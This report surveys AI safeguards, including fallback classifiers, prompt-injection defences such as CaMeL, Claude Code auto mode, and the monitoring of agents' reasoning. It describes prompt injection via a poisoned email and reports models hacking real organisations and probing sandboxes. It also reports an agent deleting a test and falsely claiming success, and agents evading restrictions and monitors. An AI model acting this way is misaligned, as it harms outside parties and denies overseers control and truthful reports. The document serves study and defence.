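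Anthropic gave up the silent version, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." On 11 June, Anthropic revised the system card to describe a safeguard that falls back to an Opus model, like the others. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of restriction entirely. Making the safeguard visible solves the problem of undetectable mistakes, but it does not settle whether a company should restrict work that might compete with its own.

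### Capping a model's activations

Developers can also steer activations to keep a model's behaviour steady. *The Assistant Axis*, a paper that Christina Lu and colleagues published in January 2026, tests a method called activation capping. The researchers had open-weight models play 275 characters and recorded the activations for each. The activations varied most along a direction that ran from helpful professionals, such as consultants, to fantastical figures, such as ghosts. The researchers called this direction the assistant axis.

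A model's position on the axis is a single number, *r*, which the system can calculate from the activations *h* and the axis direction *v* (a vector of length one):

*r* = *h* · *v*

The researchers set a floor, *τ*, based on the model's usual range. When *r* is at or above the floor, the system changes nothing. When *r* falls below it, the system adds just enough of the axis direction to bring it back:

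*h*′ = *h* + (*τ* − *r*) × *v*

For example, if the floor is 5 and the reading is 2, the system adds 3 units of *v*. The parts of the activations unrelated to the axis stay the same.

In the paper's tests, capping roughly halved the rate of harmful responses to jailbreaks that relied on giving the model a persona, with little effect on scores in capability tests. The models tended to drift from their usual role in therapy-like conversations, which OpenAI's router is meant to catch. Capping limits the drift inside the model, so it needs no second model and no decision about which topics count as sensitive.

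Capping is a poor substitute for a classifier when the danger comes from a skill, because a model can write an exploit while still acting as a professional assistant. A method that leaves half of the harmful responses in place is too weak for requests about biological weapons. Capping could also make legitimate role-play duller, such as when a model voices a villain for a novelist.

### Lifting the limit for vetted users

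None of these responses helps a professional whose ordinary work looks dangerous. For such users, Anthropic offers Mythos, which lifts some of Fable's safeguards for customers the company has checked. At the June launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, which it had used since April to share an earlier Mythos model with cyberdefenders. It planned to add partners gradually, in consultation with the US government, and to open a programme that other organisations could apply to.

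When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, biologists could get it through the Life Sciences Verification Program, but the Cyber Verification Program did not yet include it. Anthropic advised security professionals whose work Fable blocked to use Opus 5 through the cyber programme in the meantime. By the release of version 5.2 on 9 November, organisations could apply for Mythos through either programme, and Anthropic had recently expanded both. A security company outside Glasswing therefore waited between three and five months for a way to apply.

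Anthropic also offers some of the same capability through Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1. It scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Every Claude Enterprise customer can use it. Because the product limits what people can do with the model, Anthropic can be less strict about who gets access.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can request access for a whole team, and researchers who need more permissive models can apply for an invitation. Verified users must still follow OpenAI's rules against stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse fewer defensive requests. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, by contrast, share the same weights.

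Vetting provides information that no classifier can get from a conversation. This is particularly important for Mythos 5.1, which readily accepts unverified claims of authorisation.

A developer that has verified a company still doesn't know who is making each request or why. Vetting also favours applicants with institutions behind them. A hospital's security team can prove its identity and purpose more easily than a freelance security researcher can.

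### What fallback does to performance

How much fallback affects users without an exemption depends heavily on the kind of work they do. Fable 5 falls back in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but the rate is much higher in technical tasks. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, cites the Fable 5 system card as showing that 20.9 percent of trials on the Terminal-Bench benchmark switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Fable 5 still scored only slightly below Mythos 5 on most coding tests, presumably because Opus 4.8 could finish many of the tasks.

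The gap of about five points in the next version was measured on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and computer-aided design. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent, so Fable succeeded about one-twelfth less often than Mythos.

The size of that loss is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.3 to 2.8 points, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to ten points. But both models attempted the same tasks, so the comparison is probably somewhat more precise than this calculation suggests.

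Fable 5.1 still scored above Opus 5, at 52.3 percent. On this benchmark, a customer is therefore better off losing five points to the safeguards than avoiding them by using Opus 5, the next model down.

### What fallback does to behaviour

A weaker model may also behave worse. Anthropic usually audits its models without their surrounding safeguards, but for Fable 5.1 it also ran a smaller audit of the whole system, with about 720 investigations per model. The smaller audit found that fallback made several scores slightly worse, including the one for overall misaligned behaviour. When a classifier triggered a switch to a less aligned model, that model took less aligned actions in the rest of the conversation.

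The combined score is essentially a weighted average. If a share *f* of the behaviour comes from the fallback model, then

system score = (1 − *f*) × main model's score + *f* × fallback model's score

As a hypothetical example, suppose the main model scores 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, and the fallback model scores 2.0. If the fallback model produces a fifth of the system's behaviour, the system scores 1.6. A clearly worse fallback model can therefore make the system only slightly worse overall.

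Anthropic points out that the older fallback model is also less able to do serious harm. It says that at scores this low, categories such as cooperation with misuse mainly measure whether a model will give slight help, not how dangerous that help is. This defence is reasonable when a malicious user wants a skill that the fallback model lacks, but weaker for failures that require no special skill, such as deleting the wrong file.

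The audit doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of fallback. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with a version of Mythos 5.1 that had no cyber classifiers and responded to other flags by blocking, and a model can't misbehave further in a blocked conversation. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly worse than Fable 5.1 for helping with prohibited hacking because it lacked cyber classifiers. The sample was smaller than the main audit's 4,100 investigations, which made the margins of error about 2.4 times as wide.

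### Prompt injections that succeed on the fallback model

The clearest side effect concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. The system card supports this only for the coding tests. The table shows results for Fable 5.1 without Anthropic's extra safeguards against prompt injection.

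| Test | Share sent to a fallback model | Successes on the fallback model | Successes on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark of known attacks | 23% | 1 in 1,653 | 4 in 5,471 |
| Coding, older automated attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 in 369 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | about 64% | about 89% | 0 in 2,826 |
| Computer use | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Browser use | 16% | 21, or about 12% | 8, or about 1% |

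(The 89 percent follows from the overall success rate of 56.87 percent, since every success came from the 64 percent of requests that fell back. The browser percentages follow from 1,100 attempts.)

Fallback made no difference on the Gray Swan benchmark but a very large difference in the coding tests. In those tests, none of the 2,826 attempts on Fable 5.1 itself succeeded, so the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below about 0.1 percent. Most of the attacks that reached Opus 4.8 succeeded.

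Part of this difference comes from how the tests work. Gray Swan trained its automated attackers against earlier Claude models, and Anthropic's testers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, so the attacks are probably better suited to Opus 4.8 than to Fable 5.1. The attackers also practised on the coding scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each, which real attackers rarely get. The classifier determined which requests fell back, so the two groups may have contained different attacks.

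Even so, the design can put an innocent user at greater risk when their agent opens a malicious file. Hidden instructions in the file to steal data or damage a system can resemble a cyberattack, so a classifier may hand the conversation to a model that is more likely to obey them. The cyber safeguard still works as intended when the user is the attacker.

Adding probes that look for injected instructions lowered the stronger attacker's overall success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87 to 12.80 percent, the lowest rate among the models tested with those probes. With Anthropic's fullest set of safeguards for agents, none of the browser attacks succeeded. Anthropic says it is working on how the different classifiers interact.

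Fable 5.2's lower block rate means fewer fallbacks, which should reduce both the performance loss and the exposure to injection if the remaining blocks fall on similar work. Anthropic could also choose a fallback model that resists injection better. Without the extra probes, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 19.47 percent of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, far less often than against Opus 4.8. Anthropic would still have to confirm that Sonnet 5 was safe to receive hacking requests, because a fallback model must also be of little use to attackers.

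## Limiting what an agent can do

An agent acts on its own output, whereas a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can delete a folder, send an email or pay a bill, sometimes hours after anyone last looked at its work. Its developer therefore has to limit which files, accounts and networks the agent can reach and what it can do there, as well as control what it says. These limits hold whether the agent has misread its instructions, gone beyond its task or followed an attacker's instructions.

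### Why prompt injection needs a workaround

Prompt injection is a weakness that developers have to work around because they can't yet remove it. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page or email as one stream of text. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that there is no known reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream while safely ignoring those in another.

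Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, or scan incoming text for them. Both make attacks less likely to succeed, but Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", considers a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks a failure by the standards of computer security. An attacker who sends 500 different emails can expect about five to get past such a detector. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites large-scale tests in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model. A developer who needs firm assurance has to assume that some injections will fool the model, and design the system so that those injections can do little harm.

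### How CaMeL handles a poisoned email

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is the best-known design of this kind. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on Willison's 2023 proposal. It uses two language models: a planner that can act but never reads text an attacker might have written, and a reader that handles outside material but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan and enforces the rules.

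Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and says the document's name and Bob's address are in the latest email about the meeting. An attacker has planted an instruction in that email for any AI that reads it to send the document to a different address.

1. The planner reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: get the email, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document, send it to that address.
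2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as coming from an untrusted source. The planner never sees the text.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the reader and asks for an email address. The reader falls for the planted line and returns the attacker's address.
4. The interpreter tags this address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the rule for the email tool, which requires a trusted recipient. The address fails, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to approve it.

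The line planted in the email couldn't add a step, because the planner had finished the program before the email was opened. It could only change a value that the program used. Willison's earlier proposal only separated the two models, so a system built on it would have sent the document to the attacker.

Under this rule, Bob's real address is also untrusted if it appears only in the email, so the system has to interrupt the user over a legitimate message. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and warn that somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date.

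### Results with and without the design

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, travel and banking tasks with injections planted in the material the agent reads. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted it for teams of agents, in which a coordinator hands work to specialists, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. They switched off the rules about values (steps 4 and 5), so the results measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance.

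| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

With CaMeL running on each agent, every attack that still succeeded exploited the handover between agents. The coordinator put outside text into its instructions to a specialist, and the specialist treated the whole message as a trusted request. The extended version removes this vulnerability by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels.

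CaMeL made little visible difference to the two strongest models because these attacks, which were a fixed set, rarely worked on them anyway. Injections that adapted to their target often succeeded against Fable 5.1's fallback model, so a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a model resists injection. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection against added steps doesn't depend on how persuasive the injection is.

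### The work it cannot do

With that protection, agents complete far fewer tasks. On a second benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Extending CaMeL across agents lowered the share for those two models by less than one additional point. *ToolFence* (2026), which tests a competing defence, also found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler filters.

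Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a user asks why a payment failed, the cause might be an expired card or a frozen account, and each calls for different next steps. An ordinary agent checks the cause before deciding what to do, but CaMeL's planner has to write out every possibility beforehand, and the agent gets stuck if it meets one the planner didn't foresee. In some tests, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the coordinator's fixed program carried on with the wrong figures.

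Planning ahead is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because almost anything might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents by having the planner prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and other surprises. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could still mislead the model that reads the screen, and so steer the agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. Rules about data values help little here, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to.

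For agents with well-defined tools, the rules block attacks but also prevent some legitimate tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the rules on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 attempts, about half as many as with the rules off. Several of these tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it, for instance by paying whoever the file names. A strict rule has to forbid that because the payee comes from an untrusted source.

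Loosening the rule lets the agent pay real bills, but also forged ones. If the user has asked it to pay whatever the file says, and an attacker has replaced the file's contents, the agent is following its instructions correctly when it pays the forged bill. Debenedetti and colleagues encountered the same case and placed it outside the threats that CaMeL addresses. Preventing such a payment would require judging whether the bill is genuine, which can't be done by tracking where the text came from.

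### Newer designs

Several designs from 2026 try to recover the lost work. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planner can mark a particular outside value as trusted. The mark appears in the plan, where a person or another program can review it. With its rules always on, this agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with no rules, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both failures involved a replaced payment file. Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking of values and gave computer-checked proofs that their own tracking is sound, except where the planner has marked a value as trusted.

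In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) replace the fixed plan with an agent that writes a small program, looks at the result and writes another. A type checker (software that rejects badly formed programs before they run) refuses any program that would break the policy. The agent no longer has to foresee everything, but the rules still reduce the number of tasks it completes. Garby and colleagues report that the system completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks without rules about where data may go and eight with them, while CaMeL completed seven with such rules. Many of the lost tasks required sending data somewhere that no secure policy would allow.

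CaMeL also wastes work because it checks its rules only as it reaches each step. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a machine from the network. If the plan leaves out the approval, CaMeL doesn't detect the problem until the disconnection step, perhaps after a long investigation. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before it starts and shows the planner the path that breaks the rule, so that the planner can write a better plan. It simplifies loops to keep the check manageable, which causes it to reject some safe plans.

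A simpler option is to keep an ordinary agent and put the rules on its tools. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a written policy into automatic checks on each tool call. Between 44 and 47 percent of injections succeeded against two undefended agents in the banking tasks. With the checks on, none of the malicious actions that the benchmark counts went through. But attackers still diverted some payments to payees the user already knew, and in nine runs of the office tasks the agent deleted things on an attacker's orders. The benchmark didn't count either as a successful attack. *Sapien* (2026), a similar system, completed about as many of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as an agent with no policy. Checks like these take less work than CaMeL, but they stop only what the written policy covers.

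### A classifier in place of the approve button

Rules for what a coding agent may do are especially hard to write, because a single command line can do almost anything. The usual control is to ask a person for approval. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention over time, a problem the company calls approval fatigue.

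Users had two ways to avoid the prompts. They could run the agent in a sandbox, which is safe but must be set up for each new capability and no longer isolates the agent once a task requires the network. Or they could switch off the checks and have no protection. The second option is risky. Anthropic has logged incidents in which its agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's login token to an internal cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. In each case the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted.

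Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, uses a classifier instead of a person to approve an agent's actions. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no check, because reading changes nothing and edits are easy to undo. The classifier, which at first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks nearly every other action before it happens. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, and its second stage reasons through whatever the first has flagged.

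| What Anthropic measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent miss rate is the figure closest to what users face. It rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) probably hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

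The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to allow an action. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, because they could contain prompt injections. Adding this material also made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. The classifier had the fewest misses when it received only the commands, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

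When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is given the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user how to proceed. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry, which makes the remaining 0.4 percent false-alarm rate tolerable on long tasks.

Anthropic also encountered the handover problem that Peters-Gill and colleagues describe. Another agent's instructions look to a subagent like the user's own. Auto mode therefore checks each task when one agent delegates it to another, while it is still clear whether the user asked for it.

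### Whether the classifier beats a person

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. About 17 percent of testers refused the command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

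A person and the classifier together would have caught 943, just six more than the classifier alone. That is a small gain for dozens of interruptions a day, and it weakens the general case for human approval as a safeguard. Requiring approval would have protected the shared file in Gray Swan's cheating scenario only if the person had read the request.

However, the testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment and had little to lose. Developers may well take more care with their own code. Anthropic's evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret than the experiment because people who choose auto mode may do different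 kinds of work.

Outside tests of how well the classifier withstands deliberate attack have had mixed results. After two weeks of work with the evaluation company Apollo Research, it missed 7 percent of a set of synthetic attacks, down from 12 percent. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. That shows little about auto mode, though, because the models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks, and only 0.09 percent succeeded when the checks were off.

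Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. These changes are rarer than routine ones, so a reviewer is more likely to stay alert.

### When the sandbox has a hole in it

Isolation should contain the damage when a classifier misses something, but it was absent in four incidents in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes how Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, all built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July and the fourth on 9 September.

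| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
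| An internal research model | Broke into other organisations' accounts | Decided it was in a replica of the internet, and stopped when it realised it wasn't |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems | Treated them as part of the exercise, and tried to abandon the task eight times |

The models' cybersecurity safeguards were off, as in other capability tests, so isolation was the main barrier left between a capable attacker and the internet. Nobody had made sure that it was working. Anthropic later found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents from the July disclosure. But they would have been triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, because the instructions described a hacking exercise, and would therefore have blocked the test itself as well.

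Auto mode would have been a more practical second barrier, but it would not have worked equally well on every model. Anthropic replayed the transcripts and found that auto mode would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, probably enough to stop both. It would have denied only 7 percent of the research model's actions, which looked like an ordinary exercise. Hiding the agent's explanations was wise, however. An offline monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

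The hole also went unnoticed for months. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. It has since added monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. This is a sensible fix because it tests whether the restriction is in force while the agent is working. A sentence in the prompt can't do this, and in these exercises the sentence was false and gave the models a reason to dismiss signs that they were attacking real people.

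Other developers had similar trouble. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board over several days to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the model then took unauthorised actions online.

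### What the models did without the restriction

Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented all four of its incidents. But how much harm the open connection did depended on how the models behaved. The research model stopped when it understood where it was, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran that moment. Mythos 5 went much further. When Anthropic edited its transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

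In July, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it considered this explanation too generous to the models. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the transcript were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on with the task.

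The company then rebuilt the situation as a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the setting was fake. The comparison between models is more informative. In a related test, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 59 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

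Part of the difference seems to come from training. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 on some tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, and rewarded it only for accepting failure. It instead released a version without that training, which employees found much more usable and which did only slightly worse in the safety tests of the time. Anthropic now thinks that choice was a mistake. In a later experiment with a wider range of such training, the model's tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence fell from an average of 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale.

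## Keeping a model's reasoning readable and monitoring it

Anthropic could study how Mythos 5 explained away inconvenient evidence because the model had written out its reasoning as it worked. The attacks alone would have shown what the model did, but Anthropic could only have guessed why. A model's behaviour is legible if it leaves a trace that a person or another model can understand. A developer can interrupt a failure in progress only if such a trace exists and a person or monitoring system reads it in time.

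Legibility also depends on the reader. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) gives the example of a model whose output is perfectly faithful but in French, which its monitor doesn't understand. The paper therefore studies monitorability, which it defines as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it more broadly as how well we can tell, from all the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

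### What each trace can reveal

A working agent produces three kinds of trace: its actions, its chain of thought and its internal activations. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which the first two contained different information. An agent updating a set of software tests failed to convert one, deleted it, and then reported that the tests had been converted. The deleted test appeared in its reasoning but not in the relevant part of its summary to the user. Zhang's team at the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2 percent of them, and severe evasion of monitoring in about as many.

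Actions include the agent's tool calls and its final answer. The tool log is the most reliable evidence of what happened, because it records the test's deletion whatever the agent later says. But it often leaves the purpose unclear, since programmers routinely delete obsolete tests and an honest deletion looks the same in the log as a cover-up.

The chain of thought can reveal an agent's purpose, sometimes before the agent acts. However, it is not a complete record of the model's computation, and researchers have long worried that it may not match the process that produced the answer. Guan and colleagues argue that the match can be imperfect as long as a monitor gets enough information to predict the behaviour that matters.

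Activations can contain information that the model never writes down, but nobody can read them directly. The misuse probes that screen users' requests each extract one fact from the activations, such as whether the subject is dangerous, so finding out what else the activations contain requires other tools.

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as Anthropic's was misled by Mythos 5's repeated claims that it was in a simulation. In a few cases during training runs, Guan and colleagues' monitors were also misled by text in an agent's final response, apparently aimed at the model grading the agent's work. They suggest combining monitors that see different traces. This would help in both cases because some of the monitors would not see the misleading text.

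### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI monitors the agents that write code for its own staff. These agents can use some of the company's systems, read the code behind its safeguards and, in some cases, try to change those safeguards. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes the monitoring system as it stood in March.

1. An agent finishes a session. Within 30 minutes, a monitor built on the GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviews it.
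2. The monitor reads the whole conversation, including the messages, the chain of thought, the tool calls and what the tools returned.
3. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules, and gives any suspicious case a category and a level of severity.
4. Staff investigate the suspicious cases. They don't see the rest, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they read.

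In five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, fewer than one session in 10,000, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. Typically, an agent tried too hard to finish its task and worked around a restriction.

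The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported, along with others that nobody had noticed. This is encouraging, but it measures recall only on failures obvious enough for employees to spot. The sample may also be small. If employees had reported 30 cases, for example, a monitor that caught all of them could still be missing about 10 percent of similar cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly in a test where agents tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use.

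In one case OpenAI investigated, an agent that had been denied access tried several ways around the restriction, disguising what it was doing, before it settled on a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the wording of the developer prompt, the agent's standing instructions, had encouraged this behavior, and rewrote the prompt. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop, so the prompt was evidently not the only cause.

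Less than 0.1 percent of traffic was outside the monitor's reach, mostly in custom or local setups. In a service with 20 million sessions, that could still mean up to 20,000 unmonitored sessions, or 20 times the number of moderate alerts. Unusual setups may also be riskier than standard ones. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports later, less favourable estimates by outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research who worked inside OpenAI that summer. They estimated that 99.2 percent of traffic from OpenAI's internal Codex coding agents was eligible for monitoring, but only 75 to 94 percent of agent traffic from its strongest models was. A fault that OpenAI has since fixed also left about 10 percent of the eligible Codex traffic unread from May to July.

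By the end of October, OpenAI had a more elaborate system with four layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). People respond to what these layers find.

### A model taken offline and put back

A review half an hour after the end of a session comes too late for an agent that can work alone for days. OpenAI built such a model, which disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, and used it internally on a limited scale in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way out. In one case, it published its results on a public website although its instructions limited it to the company's internal chat.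 In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check blocking it.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught this behaviour, so the company paused internal use of the model. In the second case, staff could easily tell what the model was doing because it had written, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was getting around the check.

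The existing controls had judged one action at a time, but an agent can do something forbidden through a series of steps that each look acceptable, so it helps to look at the whole series. Suppose that one session in 10,000 involves an attempt to get around a restriction, and that each step in such a session is 1.5 times as likely to occur there as in ordinary work. A single step raises the probability of an attempt from 1 in 10,000 to only about 1.5 in 10,000, which is too low to justify an alarm. After 20 such steps, if they are independent, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and the probability is about one in four, which is high enough to justify one.

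OpenAI made four changes before it restored access.

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, which helped it to stay within its limits for longer.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

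The replay is fair evidence that the monitor catches failures like the ones OpenAI already knew about. It also shows, as thezvi points out, that the model still tried to misbehave, which is less reassuring. He doubts that forgotten instructions were the main problem, and the model's open remarks about getting around a check support him, because they show that it had not forgotten the check. OpenAI's measures therefore seem to have contained the tendency more than they removed it. That is a reasonable basis for limited use by the company's own staff, but a weaker one for public release.

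The pause also leaves the decision to the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm seems false. In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, people seldom refused even dangerous commands. A rare alert probably gets more attention than a routine prompt, but only if false alarms are rare. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less.

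### Three ways to test a monitor

To rely on a monitor, a developer has to know how much the monitor can infer from the traces it reads. That is hard to measure in real traffic, because nobody knows the right answer for each session. Guan and colleagues built 13 tests in which the right answer is known or can be estimated. In most results, the monitor is GPT-5 Thinking, set to reason at length.

An intervention test changes one thing in the model's input and checks whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with four options, and some runs include a hint that a professor favours D. The model picks D 25 percent of the time without the hint and 85 percent of the time with it. The hint must therefore have caused at least 60 of every 85 D answers in the runs that include it, or 71 percent. A monitor gets a perfect recall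 score if it reports the hint's influence in at least 71 percent of those D answers.

This is a lenient standard. A model that follows the hint 80 percent of the time and otherwise guesses would produce the same figures, since 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. The hint would then cause 80 of the 85 answers, and a monitor could miss a quarter of those 80 and still get full marks. Guan and colleagues chose the lower bound because they can't tell which individual answers the hint caused. They also wrote more realistic versions, such as one that adds a patient's own opinion to a set of medical notes.

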